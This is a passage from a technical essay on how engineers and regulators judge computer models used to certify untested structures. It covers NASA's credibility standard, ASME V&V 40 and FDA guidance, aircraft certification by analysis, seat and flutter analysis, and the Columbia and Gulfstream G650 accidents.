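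### What "similar" can mean for a shape with no ancestor

An optimizer may propose a shape with no tested predecessor. Engineers can still ask whether it resembles tested objects in geometry, physical regime or failure mode.

Geometry is the easiest property to compare, but two designs with nearly the same shape can behave differently. Garcia lists a change in the mass of a control surface, for example from painting it, among the changes that typically require a new flutter assessment. Paint barely changes the surface's shape, but the added mass can change how it vibrates. Garcia also warns that a local change can affect the flutter of a distant part of the aircraft, so engineers cannot limit the comparison to the part they changed.

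Two objects are in the same physical regime if the same effects dominate their behavior. Engineers check this with dimensionless numbers, which are ratios whose units cancel, so that they can compare objects of very different sizes. For the strut, a useful one is

λ = √(yield strength / buckling stress)

A strut with λ well below 1 yields, and one with λ well above 1 buckles. The struts the company tested had λ between about 0.2 and 0.6, but the slender strut has a λ of 1.8. The engineers could have seen from this difference that their tests did not apply to it. Conversely, a thin strut in a printed part and a steel column in a building can have the same λ and buckle in the same way.

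Often several such numbers matter at once. In airflow, the Reynolds number compares the air's inertia with its viscosity, and the Mach number compares its speed with the speed of sound. A quarter-scale model in ordinary air needs a wind of 240 meters per second to match the Reynolds number of an airliner landing at 60 meters per second. At that speed, about 70 percent of the speed of sound, the Mach number no longer matches and the air compresses noticeably. Engineers have to know which number matters more for the quantity they want to predict.

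For strength, the failure mode is probably the most important point of comparison. A test to destruction measures the load at which one kind of failure occurs. It shows only that other kinds would have needed at least as much load in that specimen. If the new shape fails in a different way, the old tests do not measure strength against that kind of failure. AMC 25.307 does not list failure mode as a point of comparison, although its "test experience" item partly covers it.

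There is a good argument for using a tested model to predict small elastic deflections in a shape unlike those tested, because the same equations apply to metal in any shape. The argument is much weaker for failure, which often depends on flaws, rough surfaces and slightly crooked parts that the model leaves out. EASA and the FAA accept standard formulas as reliable where load paths are well defined, but for complex aircraft structures they consider finite element models reliable only when full-scale tests have validated them.

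Dimensionless numbers also help only with effects that engineers have already thought of. EASA suggests methods such as the phenomena identification and ranking technique (PIRT) for finding gaps before the analysis starts. In PIRT, specialists list the physical effects that could influence the result, rank them by importance, and rate how well the model and the available data cover each one. Effects that are important but poorly covered become priorities for testing. The written list also gives a regulator something specific to challenge. However, specialists can still leave out an effect, and are most likely to when the shape is unfamiliar.

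### A lattice bracket in a known alloy

Suppose a company has tested solid, machined aluminum brackets to failure, and its model predicted the results well. An optimizer now proposes a 3D-printed bracket in the same alloy, for the same loads. It is a lattice of round struts 2 millimeters thick and up to 40 millimeters long, so their slenderness goes up to 80. The company can sort its predictions like this:

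| Prediction | Evidence from the solid brackets | Status for the lattice |
|---|---|---|
| Loads on the bracket | Same loads and mounting | Interpolation |
| Deflection under small loads | Same elastic behavior | Close to interpolation, if the struts are dense and the right size |
| Yield and breaking strength of the metal | Coupons of machined alloy | Extrapolation until the company tests printed coupons |
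| Buckling of struts | None, because the solid brackets were too stocky to buckle | Extrapolation |
| Cracking under repeated loads | Smooth, machined surfaces | Extrapolation, because printed surfaces are rougher |
| Load sharing after one strut breaks | None | Extrapolation |

EASA's *CS 25.601 General* lists additive manufacturing among the methods that set a material's characteristics only near the end of production. The strength of a thin printed strut therefore depends on how the company printed it, and coupons cut from a rolled plate are poor evidence for that strength, even if the alloy is the same.

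Buckling is the most worrying item. The buckling stress is 108 megapascals only if the ends of the strut rotate freely. If the junctions held the ends rigidly, it would be four times as high, 432 megapascals, and the strut would probably yield first. Real junctions are somewhere in between, so their stiffness could determine how the bracket fails. None of the tests on solid brackets measured that stiffness.

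Like the branching bracket, the lattice would almost certainly count as new structure. Sorting the predictions does not change that, but it helps the company decide what to test first. The company could pull printed coupons, crush single struts and small groups of joined struts, and only then load a complete bracket to failure.

Those tests would also give later designs a tested predecessor. If the company tests struts with a slenderness from 20 to 90 and then restricts the optimizer to that range, it could argue that the next lattice is similar new structure and needs only limited testing. *Reliability of Composite Analysis*, in which EASA specialists Herman and Doeland outline how to reduce the testing of composite airframes, also concentrates on similar new structures and leaves new structures for a later step.

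## Matching the evidence to the consequences of error

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. While the crew was in orbit, engineers used a model called Crater to estimate the damage to the wing's heat-resistant tiles. Crater's test data covered foam pieces of about 3 cubic inches, and the engineers estimated the piece that hit the wing at about 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times as large. Crater predicted that the foam would go through a tile, but the engineers expected the model to overestimate damage and concluded that the shuttle could land safely. On February 1 Columbia broke up during re-entry and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticized the use of Crater so far outside its test conditions.

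In 2004 a NASA report examined what the rest of the agency should learn from the Columbia inquiry, and one of its actions led to the simulation standard discussed earlier. NASA published the first full version in 2008 and the current one in March 2024. One of the standard's requirements closely fits the Columbia case. Analysts who use a model outside its permitted uses or validation domain must attach a warning to the results. The warning must state which limit they exceeded, by how much, and how this could affect the results.

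The standard also rests on the idea, shared by other industries, that engineers need more evidence when more of the decision depends on the model and when a wrong decision would do more harm. A rough model may be good enough to decide which of two brackets to study first, but it would be a poor basis for trusting one of them to hold a heavy tank over a hospital bed.

### NASA's criticality matrix

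NASA uses a matrix whose rows give the model's influence on the decision and whose columns give the consequence of a wrong decision.

| Model influence | Negligible | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: Controlling | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| 4: Significant | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 3: Moderate | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
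| 2: Minor | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| 1: Negligible | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

Models in the red boxes of the matrix are clear candidates for the whole standard. For models in the yellow boxes, project managers and the agency's technical authority decide together whether to follow it. For models in the green boxes, there is no pressing reason to follow it. Projects may adjust the matrix to their own situation.

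A catastrophic consequence can be a death, a permanent disability, the total loss of hardware or a cost overrun that cancels a program. No box in the catastrophic column is green, so a decision that could kill someone gets at least some scrutiny even when the model has little influence on it.

For an object that nobody has tested, the model's influence is normally 4 if engineers have ample test data on similar objects or credible results from a second model, and 5 otherwise. When the consequence is moderate, adding the second model moves the decision from red to yellow. Giving a second model this much weight seems generous, because two models can leave out the same physics. Two programs that both ignore buckling would agree on the wrong answer for the slender strut in the previous section.

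### Scoring the model and its results

The matrix shows how much care a decision deserves. To describe the evidence itself, NASA has projects score eleven factors from 0 to 4. Five concern the model's capability: the origin of the data used to build it, verification, validation, technical review, and the management of its development. The other six concern a particular set of results: how well the new use matches earlier ones, the origin of the input data, uncertainty, robustness, technical review, and the management of the analysis. Until the 2024 revision, projects scored the model and its results in a single assessment. NASA separated the two because some teams only build models and others only use them.

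The levels for validation are the most relevant to an untested object:

| Level | What the model's results have to match | How much the comparison has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Measurements on the real system in its operating environment | The whole range of operation and every output |
| 3 | Measurements on the real system in a representative environment | A significant part of the range and all important outputs |
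| 2 | Measurements on a representative system | Points within the range and at least some important outputs |
| 1 | No measurements, but the concept behind the model is sound and addresses the problem | Not applicable |
| 0 | "Insufficient evidence" | Not applicable |

If nobody has tested the real object, the model can't get above level 2 by direct comparison with measurements. A project can still reach a higher level by comparing its model with a more detailed one that has itself earned level 3 or 4, or by defining the "real-world system" broadly. NASA lets that term mean anything from one specific object to a whole class of objects, so a company that treats all its brackets as one system could claim level 3 for a bracket it has never tested. Whether that is reasonable depends on the similarity arguments in the previous section, and the score alone does not show which definition the company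 used.

The results "compare favorably" with measurements only if they meet criteria the project set beforehand. At a minimum, the uncertainty ranges of the model and the measurements must overlap, and imprecise measurements again make this overlap easier to achieve.

The other scales work similarly. For uncertainty, a project earns level 1 by describing the sources in words, level 2 by putting numbers on most of them, and level 3 by calculating how all the known sources affect most of the results. Level 4 adds a statistical analysis of every output. Robustness measures how well analysts know which inputs the results are sensitive to. Level 2 requires knowing the effect of a few inputs (as a guideline, less than 20 percent), level 3 of many (20 to 50 percent), and level 4 of most (more than half). The higher levels also require analysts to have identified the inputs that affect the results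 most.

A factor reaches a level only if it meets every condition for that level. NASA also tells projects not to combine the scores or compare one factor with another, because excellent verification does not make up for missing validation.

### Who accepts a shortfall

NASA does not require any particular score. Each program sets the lowest scores it considers acceptable, and the technical authority approves the criteria. NASA expects programs to use the matrix when setting these minimums but gives no formula for converting a red box into, say, a minimum validation score of 3.

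A model that misses its thresholds can still support a decision. The analysts have to report the size of each gap to the decision makers, with a warning and at least a rough estimate of its effect. They also report the risks of relying on the results and the reasons for accepting those risks. NASA recommends including any dissenting technical opinions. The decision makers then judge whether the results are good enough. A project needs formal approval from the technical authority to change or drop any of the standard's requirements.

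This arrangement addresses one of the failures in the Columbia case, in which managers heard the conclusion that the shuttle was safe but did not fully grasp how weak the analysis behind it was. Managers who do understand a weakness can still accept it because the schedule is tight.

### From a question to adequate evidence

Medical engineers take a similar approach in ASME's V&V 40 standard, published in 2018. A stent or artificial knee can injure a patient if it breaks, and manufacturers often use simulation to support their claims that it won't. In an early presentation, *V&V for Computational Modeling for Medical Devices*, the ASME committee said it wanted to settle "how much" verification and validation a model needs, since other standards already covered how to do them. The committee cited a document on NASA's standards website for this approach.

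The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on V&V 40 in its guidance *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). One reason it gave was that manufacturers often failed to explain clearly why their models were credible. The guidance is not legally binding. The FDA explained it step by step in a webinar of the same title (2024).

The manufacturer begins with a *question of interest*, which must be about the real world, not the model. For example, the manufacturer might ask whether a metal implant will resist fatigue cracking under the worst squeezing it is likely to undergo in the body. This is a better question than "Is the device safe?", which is too broad.

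The next step is to define the *context of use*, which covers what the model will predict and what other evidence will help answer the question. For the implant, the manufacturer might combine the model's predictions with fatigue tests to estimate a safety factor.

The manufacturer then assesses the *model risk*, the possibility that the model leads to a wrong decision and so to harm. As in NASA's matrix, model risk combines model influence with decision consequence. FDA scientist Pras Pathmanathan stressed that the consequence depends only on the question. If a broken implant would kill the patient, the consequence is high however good the model is. The influence depends on the context of use, so a manufacturer can reduce it by adding a test.

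The risk determines the *credibility goals*. *Recommendations for finite element modelling of nickel-titanium stents* lists the 13 factors for which manufacturers set goals under V&V 40. Five concern verification, including discretization error and user error. Six concern validation, including the number of test samples, the test conditions and the rigor of the comparison. The last two concern applicability, meaning how relevant the validation is to the question at hand.

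For each factor, the manufacturer writes a *gradation*, a list of increasingly rigorous options, and chooses one that suits the risk. For test samples, the options might be a single sample, several samples, or enough for statistical analysis. For comparing the model's output with the experiment's, ASME's early draft listed four options: looking at the two results side by side, calculating the difference, including the uncertainty of either the model or the experiment, and including the uncertainty of both.

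The manufacturer then examines how close the tests came to the context of use. *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that predicts how bone changes around an artificial hip. Engineers might validate it with strain measurements on a synthetic bone in a laboratory, but the model has to cover the range of bones and loads found in real patients. Even excellent strain measurements could leave much of that range untested.

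The last step is to judge whether the evidence is adequate. The FDA recommends doing this twice, once for the plan and again for the results, and discussing the plan with the agency in between. If the manufacturer can't meet its goals, ASME's early presentation suggests changing the context of use, which changes the risk and therefore the goals. The manufacturer might, for example, use the model only to choose which implant to test, as seat makers do. ASME's official worked example of V&V 40 (2026) uses a model this way to identify the size of knee implant tray most likely to fail, which then undergoes a physical fatigue test.

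A participant in the webinar asked whether a manufacturer could get a device in the highest risk class approved based on models alone. Finn Donaldson, who leads a team of FDA reviewers, answered, "In theory, absolutely," but called it "a hard road to travel" because influence and consequence would both be at or near their maximum.

V&V 40 was easiest to apply where engineers could test a device on a laboratory bench. According to the FDA's *Workflow for Assessing the Credibility of Patient-Specific Modeling in Medical Device Software* (2025), it is harder to apply to models of individual patients, whose validation data come from clinics. The 2023 guidance therefore accepts eight kinds of evidence, including animal and clinical data. It covers only models based on physical or biological mechanisms, not purely data-driven ones. NASA, by contrast, added guidance on AI models to its handbook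 in 2026.

### Sandia's maturity model

NASA's reference list also includes the Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM), which Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano published at Sandia National Laboratories in 2007. It rates six elements of a simulation from 0 to 3: the fidelity of the geometry, the fidelity of the physics, code verification, solution verification, validation, and the treatment of uncertainty and sensitivity.

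PCMM links each level to a type of decision. Level 0 suits early scoping studies, where little depends on the model. Level 1 suits design support, and level 2 suits work that helps to qualify a high-consequence system. Level 3 is for high-consequence decisions that rest mainly on simulation. NASA leaves each program to set the link between risk and score.

Rating geometry separately could be useful for an optimized shape. Analysts often remove small fillets and holes from a model to make it easier to mesh. Removing them may do little harm in a thick machined bracket, but the fillets at the junctions of a thin lattice can determine where it breaks.

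### One bracket under both systems

Suppose a company makes a steel bracket that holds a tank of compressed oxygen on the wall of a hospital room. A new version, for a larger tank, must carry 3 kilonewtons, which includes a factor of safety. The company wants to approve the new bracket without a test.

The company has broken 12 earlier brackets of the same type by pulling them downward, and its model never overpredicted their strength by more than 8 percent. The new tank's hoses will also pull the bracket sideways, which none of the tests covered. The analysts ran the model on three meshes and found a numerical uncertainty of 2 percent. They estimated ranges for most of the model's 12 inputs but studied the effect of only two, steel strength and plate thickness. Colleagues then reviewed the analysis under the company's formal procedure.

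Under NASA's system the model's influence is 4, because the company has ample data on similar brackets but none on the new one. The consequence is catastrophic, since a falling tank could kill a patient. The box is red, and the company decides to require a 3 on every factor. Under V&V 40 the influence and the consequence are both high, so the company aims for the most rigorous option on each factor. (ASME wrote V&V 40 for medical devices, but its steps work just as well for a bracket.)

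| Evidence | NASA score, with a threshold of 3 | V&V 40 goal |
|---|---|---|
| Three meshes, 2 percent numerical uncertainty | Verification: 2 or 3 | Discretization error: met |
| Twelve earlier brackets broken, but not the new one | Validation: 2 | Test samples: probably met. Relevance to the context of use: not met |
| No sideways pull in any test | Match with earlier uses: 2 | Test conditions: not met |
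| Effect of 2 of the 12 inputs known | Robustness: 2 | Model inputs: not met |
| Formal review by colleagues | Technical review: 2 | No matching factor |

Both systems put the bracket in the highest risk category and identify the difference between the old brackets and the new one as the main weakness. They differ mostly in detail. V&V 40 rates the number of samples separately from their relevance, so the company gets credit for twelve tests, but the assessment also shows that they used the wrong bracket and an incomplete load. NASA's system puts more weight on who checked the work, and would also require a warning on the results because the sideways pull lies outside the validation domain.

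They also lead to the same remedy. If the company broke one new bracket while pulling it both downward and sideways, it could close the two most serious gaps. The test would also reduce the model's influence from 4 to 3 on NASA's scale, but the box would still be red because the tank could still kill someone.

### What the scores leave out

The table omits the bracket's strength. Suppose the model predicts that the bracket will fail at 3.1 kilonewtons. If the model overpredicts by 8 percent, as in the worst of the earlier tests, the real strength is 2.87 kilonewtons and the bracket is too weak. If the predicted strength is 6 kilonewtons, the same error leaves 5.56, nearly twice what the bracket needs. Every score is the same in both cases because the evidence about the model is the same, but only the second bracket has enough margin for an 8 percent error.

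Barna Szabó, an engineer whose company sells finite element software, makes a broader version of this criticism. He distinguishes credibility, which comes from carrying out the right activities, from reliability, which is the accuracy of a particular prediction. A model can comply fully with the NASA and ASME standards even if nobody knows the size of the error in its results. He thinks NASA's score charts measure the maturity of a process, and that treating compliance as proof that a result is trustworthy creates an "illusion of trustworthiness". He would prefer engineers to show, for instance, that they have calculated every margin of safety on a spacecraft to within 3 percent.

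The scores are ordinal, so they rank evidence but do not estimate error. A 4 is better than a 2, but not twice as good, and a rise from 2 to 3 does not reduce the error by any known amount. Some standards do report measured errors. In *Standard Practice for Finite Element Analysis (FEA) of Metallic Orthopaedic Total Knee*, calculated stresses in a knee implant tray differed from measured ones by −6.8 percent at one location and 3.1 percent at another. If a model shows a 2 percent difference in peak stress between two sizes of tray, an engineer can tell from these errors, but not from a validation score of 3, that the model may have ranked the sizes in the wrong order.

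The criticism is less fair to the standards as a whole. NASA requires analysts to report the uncertainty of their results alongside the scores, in numbers or in words, but a project can also comply by stating clearly that no estimate exists. V&V 40 includes uncertainty in its validation factors, and the FDA lists several considerations for judging adequacy, including how the predictions compare with the safety threshold.

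Defenders of scoring can also reply that scores are meant to expose missing evidence. A decision maker who sees "6 kilonewtons, plus or minus 8 percent" may not realize that the 8 percent comes from different brackets under a different load. A validation score of 2 next to a threshold of 3 prompts the decision maker to ask why. An error estimate doesn't help much with this, because nobody can calculate the error caused by an effect that the model omits and the tests never produced. Szabó accepts a similar limit, since he considers predictions reliable only within the range of the data used to calibrate the model. He would probably conclude that the prediction for the branching bracket from the first section is not yet reliable, and a low validation score would suggest the same.

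So engineers need both the scores, to help decide whether an error estimate applies to the new object, and the estimate itself, to tell whether the margin is large enough. *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques* (2017) suggests one way to connect the two for a model of blood flowing through a nozzle, where high shear stress can destroy red blood cells. It argues that the acceptable difference between model and experiment should depend on the risk and on how close the predicted stress comes to a harmful level. By that reasoning, an 8 percent error would be acceptable for the 6-kilonewton bracket but not for the 3.1-kilonewton one.

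### How consistently assessors score

A score is more useful if different people would give the same score to the same evidence. NASA says its factors can be "assessed objectively", but its standard includes no data on how often assessors agree, and some of its wording leaves room for dispute. For verification, a level 2 project uses "documented" practices, a level 3 project "rigorous" ones and a level 4 project "reliable" ones. This is why the bracket's verification could score either 2 or 3. NASA also says that scoring technical reviews may take considerable judgment.

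V&V 40 leaves even more to the assessor's judgment, because manufacturers can write their own gradations. Brent Craven, another FDA scientist, said in the webinar that justifying the amount of evidence is "somewhat subjective sometimes", and that V&V 40 doesn't quantify a model's final credibility. The nozzle paper also calls the decision that a model is sufficiently validated "often subjective", even when engineers have measured the uncertainties rigorously.

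The people who score a model often also want it to pass. NASA's highest level of technical review addresses this by requiring independent reviewers to score the evidence themselves and reproduce the outcomes. For the oxygen bracket, these reviewers would repeat the analysts' comparison with the twelve tests and decide for themselves whether the tested brackets were similar enough to the new one.

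## How aircraft are certified by analysis supported by tests

Airliner manufacturers, unlike NASA programs, cannot set their own threshold for trusting a model. Under 14 CFR 25.307, the US rule on proof of strength, they must prove the structure's strength for each critical loading condition. They may use structural analysis only for the kind of structure for which "experience has shown this method to be reliable". Otherwise they must run tests at loads high enough to verify how the structure behaves up to its required strength. The FAA rule still had this wording in February 2026, and the European CS 25.307 is nearly identical. For large helicopters, the FAA applies the same condition to both static and fatigue analysis.

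The condition applies to a method and a kind of structure together. Decades of success on riveted aluminum wings would not qualify a finite element program for a bonded composite wing. The FAA also does not keep a list of approved programs. Its fatigue specialist, Patrick Safarian, told a 2018 conference that "the FAA approves the data, not the analytical technique," according to Digital Engineering's *Live from CAASE*.

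The structure must carry its limit loads without harmful permanent deformation. It must also carry its ultimate loads, which are normally 1.5 times as high, for three seconds without failing, so a wing with a limit of 2.5 g has to hold 3.75 g. A manufacturer that shows this by analysis must account for how the structure deforms, because a wing that bends a lot carries its loads differently from a straight one.

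Even a perfect strength model gives the wrong margin if the loads are wrong. EASA wants manufacturers to validate their load calculations with flight measurements unless they can show that their methods are reliable. The test flights generally don't need to exceed about 80 percent of limit load, or 53 percent of ultimate load, and engineers extrapolate to higher loads. EASA warns that even experienced manufacturers typically cannot predict some local loads reliably, including those on flaps, control-surface hinges and "any unusual device". If calculation and measurement disagree, EASA expects the manufacturer to find the cause instead of applying a blanket correction factor.

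Calculation alone is not enough to certify an airliner against fatigue. EASA requires a limit on the airliner's total flights or flying hours, and full-scale fatigue tests must support that limit. A manufacturer can receive its certificate before these tests finish if EASA has approved the plan for completing them.

### The pyramid of tests

Most of the experience that 25.307 demands comes from the pyramid of tests introduced earlier.

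| Level | Typical specimens | What the tests tell engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Coupons | Strips of material | Stiffness, strength and how much they vary |
| Elements and details | Joints, holes, ends of stiffeners | How load passes between parts, and how they fail locally |
| Subcomponents | A wing panel, a section of spar | Buckling, and how load shifts as parts deform |
| Components and full scale | A whole wing, a nearly complete airframe | How load spreads through the whole structure |

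The statistics have to come from coupons, at the bottom of the pyramid, because nobody can break hundreds of wings. For a part whose failure would bring down the structure, aviation rules require a design strength that 99 percent of the material will exceed, with 95 percent confidence. If engineers assume nothing about how strength varies, they must test 299 coupons before they can use the weakest result as that value, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. They need fewer if they can assume a particular distribution.

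Suppose engineers are developing a stiffened wing panel. They put the coupon test results into a model of a riveted joint, predict the load at which the joint will fail, and break several joints to check. If the prediction holds, they use the joint model unchanged in the panel model. They can then use the panel test to check what is new at that level, such as buckling of the skin between the stiffeners. If the panel buckles too early, they can look for the cause in the panel-level behavior first, because they have already checked the alloy and the joint. They would lose this advantage if they adjusted the joint's stiffness in the model until the prediction matched the panel test.

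Manufacturers can also use the lower levels to cover small variations in production, so they don't have to build another wing for each one. EASA's *AMC 20-29 Composite Aircraft Structure* lets them justify the tolerances in their material and process specifications with coupon, element or subcomponent tests, or with analysis supported by test evidence.

When a test and the analysis disagree, the FAA wants the manufacturer to investigate even if the specimen survives its ultimate load. Suppose a wing holds the load with strains 20 percent above the prediction. The wing is strong enough in that condition, but the model is wrong, and the manufacturer needs the model for all the conditions it did not test.

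Sometimes a test at the top of the pyramid cannot reach the required conditions. To certify its composite fuselage, Boeing had to show that passengers could survive an impact at 30 feet per second. In one drop test, Safarian said, the facility could not lift the fuselage high enough, so it hit the ground at 22 feet per second, and the result matched the simulation. But energy rises with the square of speed, so the required impact has 86 percent more energy than the test. The match is good evidence for the model at 30 feet per second only if no new kind of crushing or breaking begins between the two speeds.

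The branching bracket from the first section could reuse only the coupon results at the bottom of an existing test pyramid, and only if the company kept the same alloy and manufacturing process. Tests of ordinary joints and panels would tell engineers little about the bracket's junctions.

### Seats

Regulators give engineers considerable freedom to use models when they have recently tested a very similar object. Airliner seats must pass sled tests with a crash dummy, some mainly downward and some mainly forward. When the FAA proposed such tests for small aircraft in 1986, it said there was too little data to let calculation replace them, but it worded the rule so that it could allow this later. It issued its first circular on seat certification by analysis in 2003, replaced it with AC 20-146A in 2018, and last amended the new version in November 2024. EASA also accepts the 2018 version,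 according to Sassofia's *EASA Aircraft Seat Certification Considerations* (2022).

Once a manufacturer's baseline seat has passed the dynamic tests, the FAA lets the manufacturer use a validated model to approve changes to the seat's shape or material, even in the parts that carry the main loads. It can also use the model when moving the seat within the cabin, for example to a place where the dummy's head would hit a softer surface at the same speed. But significant changes to the material of the floor attachments, or to the way they transfer load, require new tests.

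The tests used to validate a model have to match its intended use. Tests of a four-legged seat cannot validate a model of a three-legged one, and forward tests cannot validate predictions for a downward impact. The FAA also rejects any model validated only against another model, although NASA's scoring system permits this practice. The FAA generally expects the model's peak belt loads, spine loads and critical floor loads to be within 10 percent of those measured in the test. If nothing broke or bent permanently in the tests, the FAA has little confidence that the model can predict failure.

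For head impacts, the model has to predict the head injury criterion (HIC):

HIC = the largest value of (t₂ − t₁) × (average acceleration between t₁ and t₂)^2.5

with acceleration in g and time in seconds. A steady 60 g for 36 milliseconds gives about 1,000, the legal limit. Because of the exponent, a 10 percent error in acceleration changes the HIC by about 27 percent. The FAA asks for a match within 100 units. For a test result of 850, this means predicting the acceleration to within about 5 percent, if the duration is right.

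The FAA also recommends relying on the model's prediction only when it is below 890, well under the limit of 1,000. Results from repeated tests typically vary by up to 200 units either way, and the agency in effect treats this 400-unit range as six standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 67. A prediction of 890 (1,000 − 1.645 × 67) gives 95 percent confidence that the true value is below 1,000. The same calculation lowers the 1,500-pound limit on spine compression to 1,430 pounds.

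This allowance covers scatter between tests, so the FAA makes a separate deduction for model error, but only for one type of dummy. If the model predicted 800 and the test gave 850, the ceiling for the Hybrid II dummy falls by 50, to 840. For the FAA Hybrid III dummy, it stays at 890. A model that is 50 units too low could therefore give 889 for the Hybrid III when the true value is 939. That value is still legal, but the error uses up nearly half the allowance for scatter.

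The agency also limits how far a change can reduce structural strength. A part with a margin of safety of at least 1.0 in the baseline seat must keep at least 0.5 after the change. A part with a margin between 0.5 and 1.0 may lose up to half of it, and a part at 0.5 or below may lose up to a quarter, but neither should end up below 0.1. For example, a margin of 0.4 could fall to 0.3. These limits would constrain an optimizer that removes material until every margin is close to zero.

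For years, seat makers had trouble using the method. The FAA's *Use of Dynamic Analysis Methods for Seat Certification* (2012), a set of meeting slides, lists uncertainty about how much validation data they needed and a complaint that a HIC ceiling of 700 was too conservative. The ceiling is now 890.

### Flutter

Aircraft engineers can't safely test for flutter under the full conditions that the law requires, as a seat maker can with its baseline seat, because flutter can destroy the aircraft. A large airplane must be free of flutter up to 1.15 times its design dive speed, but test pilots don't fly that fast, so engineers rely on analysis for the last part of the range. At the top of that range, the pressure of the oncoming air is 32 percent higher than at the design dive speed.

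In simplified form, analysts solve

(s²M + sC + K − ½ρV²A) x = 0

where M, C and K describe the aircraft's mass, damping and stiffness, ρ is air density, V is speed, and A describes the air forces that the vibration itself creates. Each solution has a vibration shape x and a number s. If the real part of s is negative, the vibration dies away, and if it is positive, the vibration grows. Analysts repeat the calculation at higher and higher speeds until they find the one at which some vibration stops dying away.

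Different tests check different parts of this equation. In a ground vibration test, engineers support the aircraft on a soft suspension, shake it, and measure the frequency, shape and damping of each vibration. This checks M, C and K, but not A, because there is no airflow. Wind tunnel tests can check A. If nobody has measured the damping, analysts use a standard value at which a vibration loses about 9 percent of its amplitude in each cycle.

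Flight tests check everything together. The crew raises the speed in small steps, and at each step makes the aircraft vibrate and measures the damping before continuing. Garcia gives a step size of 5 to 10 kilometers per hour for a light aircraft near its maximum permitted speed. She calls flight testing the "last safety net", but says it is normally not reliable enough on its own for light aircraft. This is partly because the measurements are noisy and the crew may not excite the dangerous vibration strongly enough. O'Reilly's *Introduction to Aircraft Aeroelasticity and Loads* adds that no single test can fully validate the models that engineers use for certification.

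In general aviation, EASA accepts flutter analysis by itself only for modifications, or for approving an aircraft within a reduced range of flight conditions. Even then, the manufacturer may support the analysis with measured stiffness or comparison with earlier models. Garcia warns that the analysis is inaccurate for higher-frequency vibrations.

An analysis of the aircraft as designed can also miss problems that arise in service. Garcia reports that mandatory safety actions for flutter in light aircraft overwhelmingly concern control surfaces and their linkages. The causes include loose balance weights, thick paint and worn joints. Analysts therefore vary the masses and stiffnesses in the model and simulate the failure of individual parts. In one of her examples, the results were so sensitive to the balance of the ailerons that the manufacturer had to measure it and reinforce the control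 system.

Newer methods still include physical tests. In *Accelerating Aircraft Verification and Certification through an Integrated Virtual and Physical Testing Approach*, Hallez, Yadabettu and colleagues (2026) sped up the work by managing simulation and test data together. They demonstrated the approach with a ground vibration test of a full-scale F-16 fighter.

### Handling and performance

Manufacturers normally show how an aircraft handles and performs by flying it. The US rule, 14 CFR 25.21, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, also accepts "calculations based on, and equal in accuracy to, the results of testing", so a manufacturer cannot rely on a simulation that is not based on flight data. Boeing's Rob Gregg told Button that the FAA accepts analysis for minor changes, such as adding an antenna already certified on a related model. This usually reduces the number of test flights.

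Helicopter specialists in an EU-funded project have developed a more systematic approach. *Preliminary Guidelines for the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process* (Padfield, van't Hoff and colleagues, 2023) sets out three judgments that the manufacturer must make for each requirement. *Influence* is the role of the simulation: reducing the risk of a flight test, finding the critical conditions to fly, earning partial credit toward certification, or earning full credit. *Predictability* depends on how far the manufacturer has to interpolate between flown conditions or extrapolate beyond them. *Credibility* concerns how much confidence the particular use requires.

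Suppose a company has flown a helicopter in side winds of 15 and 25 knots. It could probably make a good case for partial credit at 20 knots. Full credit at 40 knots would need much stronger evidence, because the tail rotor might run out of control power between 25 and 40 knots.

Many of the requirements concern what a pilot can do, so a simulator needs more than accurate equations. Padfield and colleagues distinguish predictive fidelity (how well the model reproduces the helicopter's motion) from perceptual fidelity (what the pilot experiences in the simulator). If the image lags behind the motion, a pilot may struggle in the simulator with a helicopter that would be easy to fly in reality.

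The guidelines' planned case studies include landing without power and failures of the stability system, both of which can be dangerous to test. But the guidelines call helicopter simulation "far from perfect" and say much work remains before simulation alone could earn full credit for every requirement.

### The Gulfstream G650 accident

Flight tests also depend on predictions. *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash described in the first section, found that Gulfstream had made two bad predictions and missed several chances to correct them.

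One was V2, the takeoff speed an aircraft reaches by a height of 35 feet with one engine out. A low V2 shortens the takeoff. Gulfstream had guaranteed a takeoff distance of 6,000 feet, so it chose the lowest V2 the rules allowed, 1.13 times the stall speed. It then used speed differences from an older jet to work backward to the speeds for raising the nose and lifting off. The G650 could not fly that slowly at 35 feet, and it repeatedly exceeded the target speed. The team changed how the pilots raised the nose but did not question the target. Gulfstream already had flight data on the lowest speed at which the aircraft could leave the ground, which could have exposed the mistake. But the group that set the takeoff speeds did not review the draft report on those data until a month after the crash.

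The other was the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, at which the wing would stall near the ground. Gulfstream had estimated from wind tunnel tests and earlier aircraft that this would be 2 degrees lower than in free air. An engineer then changed the difference to 1.6 degrees, apparently after misinterpreting flight data.

| Angle of attack on the accident flight | Degrees |
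|---|---|
| Stall in free air | 14.7 |
| Predicted stall near the ground | 13.1 |
| Setting of the stall warning | 12.3 |
| Actual stall near the ground | about 11.2 |

The wing therefore stalled before the warning came on. Gulfstream had recently raised the warning's setting because the warning was interrupting the tests, but the earlier setting, equivalent to 11.6 degrees, would also have been too high.

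The same wing had stalled on two earlier flights and made the aircraft roll unexpectedly. Engineers blamed the first roll on the pilot raising the nose too far, and the second on a disturbance made worse by an unavailable damper. NTSB investigators found that Gulfstream could have calculated the correct stall angle from data it had already collected, particularly on those two flights. But the company was under pressure to meet its schedule and had no adequate process for pausing the tests until someone had explained such an event.

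The accident partly supports the case for simulation, because a simulation could have exposed the unachievable speeds. In airflow simulations run after the crash, the stall angle fell by up to 3.25 degrees, close to the reduction of roughly 3.5 degrees on the accident flight. But the analysts already knew that the wing had stalled early, so the match is weaker evidence than a blind prediction would be. The technical literature was also divided on how the ground affects maximum lift. If Gulfstream had replaced the takeoff tests with a simulator that used the wrong stall angle, the error could have reached customers' aircraft.

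### What regulators accept in 2026

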